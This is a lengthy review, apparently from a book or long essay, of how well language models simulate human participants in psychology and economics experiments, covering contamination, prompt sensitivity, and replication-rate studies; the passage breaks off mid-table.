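Rewording an experiment leaves its logic intact, so a model that knows the logic can still produce the expected behaviour. SILICA changes the payoffs as well as the wording, so that reproducing the famous result is no longer advantageous. Bin Tareaf ran it on twelve open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing, and so earns more by rejecting any offer below 40. People in the ordinary game tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. A model that recalls this pattern would therefore respond differently from one that maximizes its points only when the offer is between roughly 30 and 40. The models rarely made such offers to each other, so Bin Tareaf gave them a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50.

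Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason step by step, set the right threshold. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting would have. Qwen3-32B's threshold is close to the human one, and Bin Tareaf interprets it as memorised. This is plausible, but the model had no threshold in the ordinary game, where a memorised one should have been most likely to appear.

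Other models did not seem to be reciting anything. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40. Two others rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where accepting any offer earns points. These models probably did not understand the game, or did not respond to the amounts.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a better example of a learned script. Two players choose ten times whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting normally earns a player more in any single round, and people often defect in the last round because the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earns more. Qwen3-32B then cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the last ones. Three of the ten models that Bin Tareaf could assess defected at the end although the altered game gave them no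 reason to, most likely because they had learned from text about the ordinary game.

SILICA has limits too. Bin Tareaf worked alone, switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, and included only one reasoning model, which completed only part of the tests. Stronger models might follow the payoffs much better. SILICA also has no human answers to the altered games. Following the payoffs is a reasonable test of understanding, but people might also reject an insulting offer of 42.

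### Is memorisation a problem?

Horton and his co-authors accept that memorised results can make a fragile simulation look robust, but they reject the broader claim that models only repeat what they have read, for three reasons. First, models invent facts. Second, models without personas chose differently from people in the dictator games of Charness and Rabin, although those games are almost certainly in the training data. Third, memorisation isn't always bad. A student who memorises what an equilibrium is can apply it to new games, unlike one who memorises only that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. If social science helps to predict behaviour, a model that has absorbed it should predict better.

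The point about invented facts is weak, since a model can repeat some facts and invent others. The dictator games are better evidence, and they agree with the trust game in HumanStudy-Bench and the unnamed versions in PsyAgentBench, where models also failed to reproduce experiments that were probably in their training data. Training on a result doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it.

Contamination can explain some of a model's matches with published results even when the model fails to match others. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 published studies. The model recalls 30 of them and matches all 30. It answers the other 70 without recall and matches people in 40% of them, or 28, so the researcher sees 58 matches and 42 failures. The failures show that the model isn't simply repeating the literature, but recall produced more than half of the matches, and the success rate on new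 studies would be 40% rather than 58%.

The good student is a fair description of the model a researcher would want, and researchers can test whether a model fits it. SILICA does this with an altered ultimatum game, which one model in twelve passed. Horton and his co-authors fit a mixture of personas to one set of games and test whether it transfers to another, but both sets come from the same 2002 article, so a model is about as likely to have seen one as the other.

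A model that learns from the literature also learns its mistakes. The three authors say that acting on published theories is desirable if the theories are correct, but only about half of the papers in the large replication project by Tyner and colleagues replicated. The custody study that Park and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5 may be an example. GPT-3.5 reproduced the pattern of the original study, but the thousands of people in Many Labs 2 did not. Findings that failed to replicate are useful test cases because a model that repeats the literature will match the original study, while a model that predicts people's behaviour should match the replication.

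The most direct test of step 4 uses results that were unpublished when the model was trained. Such tests used to be rare. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, of which only one compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human answers. In that study, summarised in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate preregistered survey experiments run on representative samples of Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data.

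Recall can't explain the result for the unpublished studies. GPT-4 may have learned from reading about similar surveys, as Horton's good student does, and that is enough to predict another survey of the same kind. The correlations were low for field experiments, which observe what people do outside a survey, and for differences between groups such as men and women. The model's general knowledge was much less useful for predicting these, whether or not it had read the original studies.

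## Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

Small changes to a well-known problem can show whether a model's answer depends on the problem or on the exact text. Binz and Schulz altered four of the vignettes they had given to GPT-3, and each alteration tests something different:

- They kept the description of a city with green and blue cabs, but asked for the probability that the cab in the accident was black. This tests whether the model takes in the question. GPT-3 answered 0.2, which happens to be the witness's error rate.
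- They listed Wason's cards as 4, 7, A, K instead of A, K, 4, 7. This tests whether the order matters, which it shouldn't. GPT-3 had correctly chosen A and 7, but now chose A and K. Both times it picked A and whichever card came last, so its earlier success may have had little to do with logic.
- They wrote that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible. This tests whether the model notices. GPT-3 answered 10 cents, as it had before.
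- They turned the problem about poisonous pills into one about coloured objects that make a box sound. This tests whether the model can apply the same logic in a new setting. Asked three times whether a green object alone would set off the box, GPT-3 in effect answered no, yes and no, though the last question was a leading one.

Binz and Schulz call these mistakes unlike human ones, but they report no human answers to the altered versions. The black cab mistake is hard to see as human, but people might well make the bat mistake, because they often miss a false assumption in a question, as they did with Hagendorff and colleagues' semantic illusions. Someone who took the second "bat" for a misprint would answer the ordinary question, to which the common wrong answer is 10 cents.

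### Altered stories about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe, including their false beliefs. In one classic test, a bag contains popcorn but its label reads "chocolate", and a person who cannot see inside reads the label. The right answer is that she expects chocolate. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved such tasks about as well as nine-year-old children.

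In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the stories so that the label should no longer mislead Sam, who finds the bag. The table gives GPT-3.5's probabilities for completions of "She believes that the bag is full of".

| Story | Popcorn | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 0% | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 0% | 98% |
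| A friend has told Sam what is inside, and she believes the friend | 2% | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 10% | 87% |

Ullman also altered a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 still answered that John thought the cat was in its original location, with a probability of at least 94%, when the containers were transparent, when the cat sat on them instead of in them, and when Mark had phoned John about the move. It attributed the same false belief to Mark, who had moved the cat himself. The phone story is the least convincing variation, because Ullman kept the sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away.

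Ullman also had GPT-3.5 complete "She loves eating" for the transparent bag, and it favoured popcorn, with 58% against 36% for chocolate. An earlier version of his paper had reported the opposite. The smallest change, an accidental double space before one sentence, seems to have been the cause. It made chocolate the likelier answer, at 53%.

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should count for more than many successes. If a machine gets 5 × 5 and a hundred similar sums right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody would say it has learned to multiply with 99% accuracy. This is a good argument about whether a model has an ability. For a simulation, the frequency of such failures also matters, and Ullman's examples can't show it because he was looking for changes that would break the model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later study by Kosinski, in which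 a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

### How newer models do

Ullman's stories are public, so a newer model may have learned the answers. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote 14 new items on the same principles. They scored each answer and its explanation from 0 to 1. The table shows their average scores, with the two hardest kinds of item listed separately.

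| Model | Transparent containers, moved object (2 items) | "On" instead of "in", moved object (2 items) | The other 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

These models answer correctly after most of the changes that made GPT-3.5 fail, including the transparent bag. But almost all of them fail when someone moves an object and leaves it in plain view. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu could see the flower on returning, but Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and in its reasoning it described the story as a "classic false belief task".

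De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because a reader has to picture the scene. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) offer a related explanation in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They changed the transparent-bag story step by step and concluded that models often missed the inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. But the newer models did make that inference about the bag. A simpler possibility is that a model recognises the famous story of the moved object and gives its well-known answer, which is the role-playing problem from the previous section. A reader could also argue that Adu would walk to the chest before looking around. Human answers to the new items would show how many people read the story that way, but de Haan and colleagues tested only models.

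All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones released since may well solve the remaining items. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, an NBER working paper, reports that large advanced models already often give rational answers on the standard versions of tasks about beliefs. A current model would therefore probably get the ordinary cab problem right, but we can't infer from this how it would answer a version with a black cab.

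### Four sources of variation

Rewriting a prompt often changes several things at once. It helps to consider the wording, the order and labels of the options, the form of the answer, and the persona separately. Researchers have used different scales to measure their effects, so the effect sizes below can't be ranked precisely.

The effects of wording are often moderate, but they go in both directions. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), more detailed prompts made models up to 14.9% more resistant to availability bias, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, but up to 8.8% less resistant to a bias labelled "overattribution". Text before the question can also matter. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), eight models started with measured bias between 0.342 and 0.437. A biased message from the user before the question raised the bias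 of six models by 0.022 to 0.051, hardly changed GPT-4o's, and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 0.064.

These shifts matter because they can be larger than the uncertainty researchers usually report. Antonio Pagliaro's Bias Strength Index study (2026), which Bose describes, measured eleven biases in eight models with pairs of control and treatment prompts. Pagliaro split the uncertainty in each bias into a statistical part, which shrinks with more runs, and a systematic part, which comes from how the prompt is written. The systematic part was larger for most biases.

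As a result, many effects were significant in an analysis of individual answers but not in a stricter test that compared formulations. However, a test with only a few formulations can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result does not show that the bias is absent.

Option order can matter more than wording. *CogBias* (2026) tested three models at temperature 0. In one family of tasks, changing the order of the options changed the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. In another family, all three chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time. But GPT-3.5 almost always chose the last option on the political scale that Park and colleagues reversed, so researchers can't correct for position with one rule for all models.

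The usual remedy for order bias is to run both orders and average the results, as Binz and Schulz did with their gambles. This removes the bias from the average but can produce a misleading match with people. For example, a model that always picks the first of two options averages 50% on every question, just as an evenly divided human population would. Researchers should therefore also report the two orders separately. If the first option is always labelled "A", researchers also can't distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter. Separating the two takes four versions, with each order run under both labellings.

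The answer format includes whether the model may reason before answering. On the ten easier items written by de Haan and colleagues, Claude scored 1.00 with reasoning and 0.70 without it. The comparison is rough because there were only ten items and the version without reasoning had to explain its answers in reply to a follow-up question. GPT-5 also scored higher with more thinking effort in the garden-path study by Amouyal and colleagues. Allowing reasoning changes the model's ability as much as the format of its answer. A researcher who only wants a one-word answer still chooses whether to allow it, perhaps without noticing.

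The program that reads the answers is also part of the format. In Bose's experiment on minimal groups, the program searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so it recorded the model's refusals, which contained curly ones, as unreadable answers. The refusals were the experiment's main finding, but they stayed hidden until Bose corrected the program.

The largest shifts come from personas. Gpt-oss-120b showed a framing effect of 62 points in the textbook scenario when the prompt named the experiment. When Bose added one sentence describing the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, the effect became −32 points, meaning the model chose the safe option more often for losses than for gains. In another of Bose's experiments, someone asks the participant for a large favour, sometimes after doing them a favour first. The agreeable persona agreed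 every time and the disagreeable one almost never, with or without the earlier favour, so the experiment could not measure whether the model returns favours under either persona.

### What a prompt leaves unsaid

Even when a prompt's wording, order, format and persona are fixed, it leaves some details unspecified, and the model fills them in. Gui and Toubia (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that this undermines the basic logic of an experiment. Random assignment makes the people in each condition alike on average, but a simulated participant does not exist before the prompt. When the researcher changes one detail, the model may therefore simulate a different person in a different situation.

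Their example is the effect of price on demand. They set eleven prices for each of 40 supermarket products, from zero to twice the usual price. They first asked GPT-4o mini to fill in facts that the price in the experiment should not affect. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product, and a later expiry date.

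Gui and Toubia then asked whether the simulated customer would buy the product, and asked 1,000 Americans a similar question. The Americans bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought most at middling prices, even after Gui and Toubia excluded the unusual price of zero. A low price may have suggested that everything in the shop was cheap, or that the product was about to expire.

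Let Y be the purchase, d the price, and U everything the prompt leaves out. An experiment that sets the price measures

P(Y given do(d)) = sum over U of P(Y given d, U) × P(U)

where "do" means that the researcher imposed the price. Someone who merely observes shops measures

P(Y given d) = sum over U of P(Y given d, U) × P(U given d)

Only the last term differs. In an experiment, the other facts have the same distribution at every price, whereas in ordinary life, which most of the training text describes, they vary with the price.

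Gui and Toubia correctly add a formal point that if one prompt can stand for two questions with different correct answers, no model can answer both correctly, however good it is. This point is weaker than it sounds, because a future model could learn to read every such prompt as an experiment and would then fail only for someone who wanted the other reading. For now, the results suggest that GPT-4o mini leans towards the ordinary-life reading.

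Adding the missing facts to the prompt does not necessarily solve the problem. Demographic details made the demand curve more realistic but did not fully correct it. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing cola at $8.26, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't know the competing price, but the simulated customers decided only by comparing the two prices once the prompt mentioned it.

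They also compared the simulation with a panel of people who had answered the same pricing questions. With 14 demographic facts in the persona, the average gap between simulated and human purchase rates was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily each person spends money reduced it to 0.097. As they added measures such as risk aversion, numeracy and environmental attitudes, the gap grew again, to about 0.2. They added the measures in one fixed order, so it is hard to tell whether the number of facts or the particular facts widened the gap.

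Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explains that the survey draws the price at random from a given range and shows each customer only one price. GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, and the other GPT models they tested also improved, by 1% to more than 60%. But the new prompt also replaces "You, AI, are a customer" with a description of the model as an expert at predicting customers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of revealing the design. GPT-4o mini's error was also large with both prompts. Always answering 50% would give an average error of at most 0.5, which is lower than the error with the original prompt.

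The findings on contamination are also a reason not to reveal the design, since gpt-oss-120b conformed in Bose's line task only when the prompt named the experiment. A description of random prices reveals less than the name of a famous study, but both let a model answer from what it has learned about how participants in that kind of experiment behave.

### The typical wage of a dishwasher

Horton, Filippas and Manning take up the objection with their hiring experiment, in which an employer chooses between a dishwasher with a year of experience and one with none. They ran it with and without a sentence giving $12 an hour as the typical wage. The minimum wage of $15 had these effects:

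| | No typical wage stated | $12 stated |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the hired worker's hourly wage | $1.31 | $1.98 |
| Increase in the hired worker's experience | 0.08 years | 0.27 years |

Both differences are far larger than the standard errors, though the candidates and the minimum wage had not changed. If the prompt doesn't state the typical wage, the model may infer one from what the candidates ask for. The minimum wage raises those requests, because anyone who asked for $13 now asks for $15. The model may therefore believe that dishwashers usually earn more, in which case the experiment changes the apparent going rate as well as the wage for each candidate. Stating that the typical wage is $12 holds the going rate fixed.

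The change in the employers' behaviour can be estimated by supposing that some always hire the experienced candidate, while thrifty ones do so only if the extra cost is at most $2 an hour. (A limit of zero or $1 gives the same effects.) Over the six pairs of candidates, the minimum wage raises the hired worker's pay by $1.00 for the first group and does not change experience. For thrifty employers, it raises pay by $2.17 and experience by 0.33 years. The average effects are $1.31 on pay and 0.09 years on experience if 27% of employers are thrifty, and $1.98 and 0.28 years if 84% are. These match the two published results almost exactly, so the sentence about $12 may have made most of the simulated employers reluctant to pay much extra for a year of experience.

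The calculation can't show whether this happened because the models stopped inferring a higher going rate, as the objection predicts, or because the sentence drew attention to cost, as the competing price did for cola. Researchers could check by asking the models to fill in the typical wage in each condition, as Gui and Toubia did with past prices, or by stating other wages, such as $15.

Horton and his co-authors reply that human participants would do the same. A hiring manager who reads the scenario without a typical wage would probably guess one from the candidates' requests. They conclude that the random assignment is sound and that the problem is whether the result holds outside the experiment, as it is for all experiments.

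This is partly right. People do infer details that a vignette leaves out, so a simulated experiment that omits the typical wage might faithfully reproduce a human experiment that also omits it. But people can only fill in the situation, because their own age, income and last purchase were settled before the experiment began, whereas GPT-4o mini changed its customers' past when the price changed. The demand curves also suggest that people fill in the gaps differently from a model.

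The demand comparison is also imperfect. Each person saw 40 products at random prices, some absurdly high or low, and may soon have realised that the prices were artificial. Each call to the model showed only one product, which gave no such clue. For the dishwasher, Horton and his co-authors call it plausible, even likely, that people would respond to the typical wage as the models did. A survey with and without the sentence could test this cheaply.

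### Prompt hacking

If wording can change a result this much, a researcher can get a desired answer by trying one prompt after another and reporting the one that gives it. Horton and his co-authors compare this practice, called prompt hacking, with p-hacking, but in one respect it is harder to detect.

Suppose that an effect averages zero across reasonable wordings but varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A researcher who tries 20 wordings and keeps the one with the largest effect will find an effect of about 19 points on average. With 1,000 runs in each condition, the standard error is about 2 points, so the effect looks overwhelming. A p-hacked result from human data usually shrinks when someone repeats the study with new people, but this effect will stay at about 19 points when someone reruns the chosen prompt on the same model, because it is a real property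 of that prompt.

Researchers have several remedies, and each leaves something open.

Fixing the prompt before looking at the outcomes stops a researcher from steering towards a result. Aher and colleagues did this by adjusting their prompts only to raise the validity rate. But the result can still depend on the wording chosen. In the example above, a researcher who picks a single wording without seeing the outcomes will be off by 10 points or more about a third of the time.

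Preregistration records the prompt and the analysis in advance. With human participants this is a serious commitment, because collecting the data takes time and money and leaves records such as payments. A simulation takes minutes and costs very little, so a researcher could run it privately, register the prompt that worked, and run it again. The registration would look the same as an honest one.

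Reporting results from many variants of a prompt is the most informative remedy, because it shows how much the answers vary with the wording. Horton and his co-authors did this with translated and rewritten versions of the snow-shovel question. The researcher still chooses the variants, though, and variants that share a flaw will give similar results. If a dozen versions of the dishwasher prompt all omit the typical wage, comparing them won't show how stating it would change the answers. When the results differ, the spread alone cannot show which variant comes closest to how people respond.

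Releasing the code and prompts lets others inspect the details and run their own variants. For example, Binz and Schulz printed their prompts, so readers can see that their version of Wason's task describes cards with a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, but then shows letters. However, published code normally leaves out the prompts that the researcher discarded. It also stops working when a company withdraws the model, as happened with the GPT-3 models in Horton's first draft.

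## Replication rates across many studies

Researchers can choose which experiments to simulate as well as which prompts to use. The early papers each simulated a handful of studies, many of them famous, and Horton's hiring scenario came from his own field experiment. Reproducing four results out of four would mean little if the model would have failed on ten others. Since 2024, several teams have simulated dozens or hundreds of findings at a time, which gives a replication rate, the share of findings that a model reproduces. Park and colleagues had already calculated this rate for Many Labs 2, but from only eight studies.

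### Four standards of agreement

A replication rate depends on what counts as a match. Researchers have used four standards:

- Direction and significance: the model's effect points the same way as the human one, and both are statistically significant.
- Effect size: the model's effect is about as large as the human one.
- Correlation across studies: experiments with larger effects in people also have larger effects in the model.
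- Distribution: in each condition, the model gives each possible answer about as often as people do.

Suppose that a new appeal raises the share of people who would donate from 30% to 50%, with 100 people in each condition. The model's share rises from 0% to 100%, because it says no in every run with the old appeal and yes in every run with the new one. Both effects are significant and in the same direction, so the model meets the standard of direction and significance. It fails on effect size, because its effect is five times as large as the human effect. It also fails on distribution, because 30% of its answers to the old appeal and 50% of its answers to the new one would have to change to match people's.

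Measuring the correlation between human and model effects takes more than one experiment. If a weaker appeal moves people only from 30% to 35%, and the model again goes from 0% to 100%, the model's effect is the same for both appeals, so it can't be used to tell which appeal works better.

A model can also do well on correlation but badly on effect size, for example by always predicting exactly twice the human effect. Distribution is the most demanding standard, since a model that matched the distribution of people's answers in every condition would also meet the other three.

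### Scenario experiments from five journals

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, randomly selected ten articles published between 2015 and 2024 from each of five psychology and management journals. They replaced any article that did not suit a text model, such as those that relied on participants' own memories, bodily measurements or teamwork. The final sample contained 154 experiments in which people read a scenario and answered questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same scenarios at temperature 1, with about 1.5 times as many runs as there had been participants, and repeated the original analyses.

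GPT-4 reproduced main effects more often than interactions. A main effect is the difference that one factor makes, and an interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a discount attracts new customers but not existing ones. GPT-4 matched the direction and significance of 317 of the 417 main effects that had been significant in people and had a clear direction, or 76%. For interactions it matched 39 of 83, or 47%. The version of the study published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025 covers 156 experiments and three models, which reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions.

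The results for effect size were much worse. In the 2024 version, only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect. GPT-4 overestimated the effect in 52% of cases, where the original fell below the interval. In the other 29%, the original fell above the interval, so GPT-4's effect was too small or in the wrong direction. Dividing every simulated effect by a constant would therefore not correct them all. In the published version, the models' effects were on average two to three times as large as the human ones.

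The most worrying result is that GPT-4 produced a significant effect in 72% of the cases where the original studies had found none. The range for the three models was 68% to 83%. A significant simulated result is therefore weak evidence that an effect exists in people. Suppose that half of the effects a researcher tests are real. Even if GPT-4 detected all of them, a significant result would raise the probability that an effect is real only from 50% to 58%, which is 100 / (100 + 72). Predicting the direction of the effect would help. If GPT-4 detected 76% of real effects in the predicted direction, and half of its false positives also pointed that way, a significant result in that direction would raise the probability to about 68%, or 76 / (76 + 36).

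Cui and colleagues mention the more optimistic possibility that GPT-4 picks up real effects that were too weak for the original studies to detect. Only larger studies with people could show how often this happens. The surplus effects are also a problem for using simulated samples to indicate which published findings will hold up, as *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) proposes. That use requires the model to show no effect where people show none, and GPT-4 seldom did this.

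GPT-4's 76% replication rate measures agreement with the original publications. It is higher than the rate in human replications, where Tyner and colleagues found that about half of the papers they examined replicated. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports that success rates were similar across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. If half of the findings in GPT-4's sample would replicate with new participants, then for every 100 findings tested, GPT-4 reproduced at least 26 that would not replicate in people. Simple scenario experiments may replicate more often than average, which would lower that number.

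Contamination could also have raised the rate. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 for specific details of several articles, and it could not give them. It therefore probably did not recall exact results, but it could still have learned the direction of a finding.

### Forecasting survey experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* uses 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues described hypothetical respondents to GPT-4, showed it the message and the survey question, and asked how those people would respond. They took the difference between the answers in two conditions as the predicted effect. Cui and colleagues point out that this makes GPT-4 more of an observer than a participant, because it estimates what a group would do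 instead of answering as one member.

Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85, which equalled or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. The correlation also held for unpublished studies. This is better evidence against contamination than a model's answers about what it remembers, because it shows whether the suspected knowledge affected the predictions.

The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 with Ashokkumar as lead author. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. Correlation does not measure this error. If every prediction were exactly twice the real effect, the correlation would be 1, but each prediction would be as far off as a prediction of no effect.

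The error can also lead researchers to recruit too few people. By the 16 / d² rule, a real effect of d = 0.2 needs 400 people per group, but researchers relying on a prediction of 0.4 would recruit only 100. Their study would detect the real effect only about 29% of the time. Halving the predictions would solve the problem if they were twice the real effect in every kind of study, but Cui and colleagues' results suggest that the ratio varies a lot.

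The *Nature* paper also covers 15 megastudies, very large studies that test many treatments at once. The correlations for these were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican respondents than for other groups.

*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model forecasts of a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The pooled forecasts of 119 human experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. One model's forecasting accuracy is therefore a poor guide to another's, even when both come from the same company.

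### Field experiments

GPT-4's forecasts were much weaker for field experiments, such as a test of whether a housing voucher changes how much people work. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used an easier test in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. They collected 276 field experiments from leading economics journals and had Claude 3 Opus extract the design and conclusions of each. Claude also wrote two false versions of each conclusion, one reversed and one that usually stated no relationship. A GPT model then had to pick the true conclusion from the three.

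The model chose correctly for 78% of 1,261 conclusions, compared with 33% for random guessing. Most published conclusions probably report some effect, so a model that ruled out "no relationship" and guessed between the other options would get about half right. The papers date from 2000 to 2024, and the model may have read about many of them. The researchers discarded another 377 extracted conclusions because they were incomprehensible or did not appear in the paper.

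Chen and colleagues put each question to the model several times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Because the model was about as consistent when wrong as when right, a researcher can't find the bad predictions by repeating the question and looking for disagreement. The 78% concerns only the direction of effects, because the researchers removed exact figures from the conclusions. Choosing between "increases" and "reduces" is much easier than ranking treatments by how well they work, which may explain why this result looks much better than the low correlations.

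### Nine experiments about running a business

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 models on nine experiments from operations management, which covers tasks such as ordering stock and forecasting demand. The human data came from a project in which several independent groups had repeated ten influential experiments, with results that agreed with the originals. The study left out the tenth because it measured how fast people move sliders. A model's result counted as a replication only if the effect was in the right direction with p < 0.01. Where an experiment had two hypotheses, the model had to reproduce both.

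| Experiment | Decision-makers | Models that reproduced it (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand from past figures | One | 11 |
| Passing a private forecast to a supplier | Several | 10 |
| Ordering stock of high-profit and low-profit products | One | 9 |
| Ordering stock with one's own or the customers' money | One | 7 |
| Setting a minimum price in an auction | One | 5 |
| Bidding after feedback on missed gains | One | 5 |
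| Describing a contract as a fixed fee or a quantity discount | Several | 5 |
| Sharing stock levels along a supply chain | Several | 2 |
| Judging a product by the length of the queue | Several | 0 |

In total, the models succeeded in 54 of 99 cases, or 55%. The best models, Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B, reproduced seven experiments each, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, reproduced one.

The experiment that every model reproduced has hypotheses that are easy to satisfy. Participants forecast the next day's demand, and the researchers estimated α, the share of the latest forecasting error that a person carries over into the next forecast. The best α is 0 when demand is stable and 0.94 when it keeps shifting. The hypotheses are that people overreact in the stable case (α above 0) and underreact in the unstable one (α below 0.94). Any α between 0 and 0.94 satisfies both, even if it is the same in both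 conditions.

People had an α of 0.59 in the stable case and 0.89 in the unstable one, while GPT-4 had 0.16 and 0.33. Both results count as replications, although GPT-4 was closer to the best value than people in the stable case and much further from it in the unstable one.

In the queue experiment, four customers decide one after another whether to buy a product. Each purchase lengthens the wait, and some customers may know whether the product is good. If informed customers exist but nobody is waiting, the product is probably bad, just as an empty restaurant is a bad sign. A long wait is a good sign for the same reason. GPT-4's choices were consistent with the first inference but not the second. With a one-week wait, its uninformed customers bought 100% of the time when nobody was informed and 12% of the time when some customers might be. But it treated longer waits only as a drawback.

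DeepSeek-V3 did the reverse. With a three-week wait, its purchase rate rose from 0.7% to 89% when informed customers might be present, but it almost always bought when the wait was short. Smaller models failed at an earlier step. Llama 3.2 3B's informed customers, who knew the product's value and only had to compare two payoffs, chose correctly 39% of the time. As a result, their purchases gave the other customers almost no information, and the experiment could not have worked even if those customers had reasoned perfectly.

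Zhang and colleagues also compared the distributions of human and model answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance answers must move to turn one set into the other. The gaps were large even for the strongest models, partly because the models' answers had the wrong spread. Prompting the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap in some experiments and widened it in others. Adjusting the temperature and related settings narrowed it more reliably, but researchers need human answers to choose the best settings, and they don't have these for a new experiment.

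### Famous studies with four kinds of persona

HumanStudy-Bench contains 12 famous studies, including framing, anchoring, the trust game and the side-effect study. Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, tested ten models with four prompt designs each: no description of the participant, an instruction to act as a human participant, demographic details drawn from the original sample, and those details plus a life story.

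The main score works as follows. If π_h is the probability, given the human data, that an effect exists, and π_a is the same probability given the simulated data, then

S = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

The score is the probability that people and the model agree, meaning that both show the effect or neither does. Simulated data with no information would have π_a = 0.5 and score 0.5 whatever people did. All 40 combinations of model and design scored below that, from 0.13 to just under 0.50.

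Scores for individual tests were mostly either high or low, so a total of 0.4 is closer to getting four conclusions in ten right than to partly matching all of them. On effect size, scored from −1 to 1, no combination exceeded about 0.25. This score multiplies the correlation between human and model effects by a penalty for effects of the wrong size. A model that doubled every human effect would have a perfect correlation but score at most 0.8, so the models' errors must go well beyond exaggeration.

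Averaged over the ten models, the main score was 0.34 with no description, 0.32 with the instruction to act as a human, 0.39 with demographic details and 0.40 with the life story. Demographic details raised the score modestly for nine of the ten models. The life story also reduced refusals from 4.8% to 0.3%.

Liu and colleagues then tried drawing a model at random for each answer, to imitate the variety of a human sample. This mixture scored only about 0.26. They suggest that the models' preferences conflict, so mixing them blurs the effects.

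They also conclude that expensive models do no better than cheap ones. The evidence is weak because many of the ten models are small, cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano.

### Two tests on political opinions

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* covers four studies in which people's loyalties affected how they judged a policy. Motivated reasoning means weighing information to reach a preferred conclusion, for example by supporting an energy law because one's party does. The researchers gave ten models the original materials without assigning them a persona and compared how people and models ranked the conditions.

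Only 22 of the 40 comparisons between a model and a study were possible, because in the other 18 the model left more than 10% of the answers missing in at least one condition. Three of the 22 rank correlations were positive and significant, and the highest was 0.53. Agreement on the direction of change was also poor. GPT-4o mini, for instance, got it right in 64% of conditions in one study and 17% in another.

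A model without a persona has no party loyalty, so this is a weak test of whether it could simulate a loyal Republican or Democrat. The researchers compared its answers with those of Democrats, because models tend to lean left. They also added demographic details for some models in one study, and report that this supported their conclusion.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, published in April 2026, tests whether the same statistical analysis leads to the same conclusion when a model's answers replace people's. Participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of the 522 people, 244 also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. Three models rated the headlines at temperature 0, using personas that included each participant's political affiliation.

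The table gives the label's effects as partial η², roughly the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside.

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
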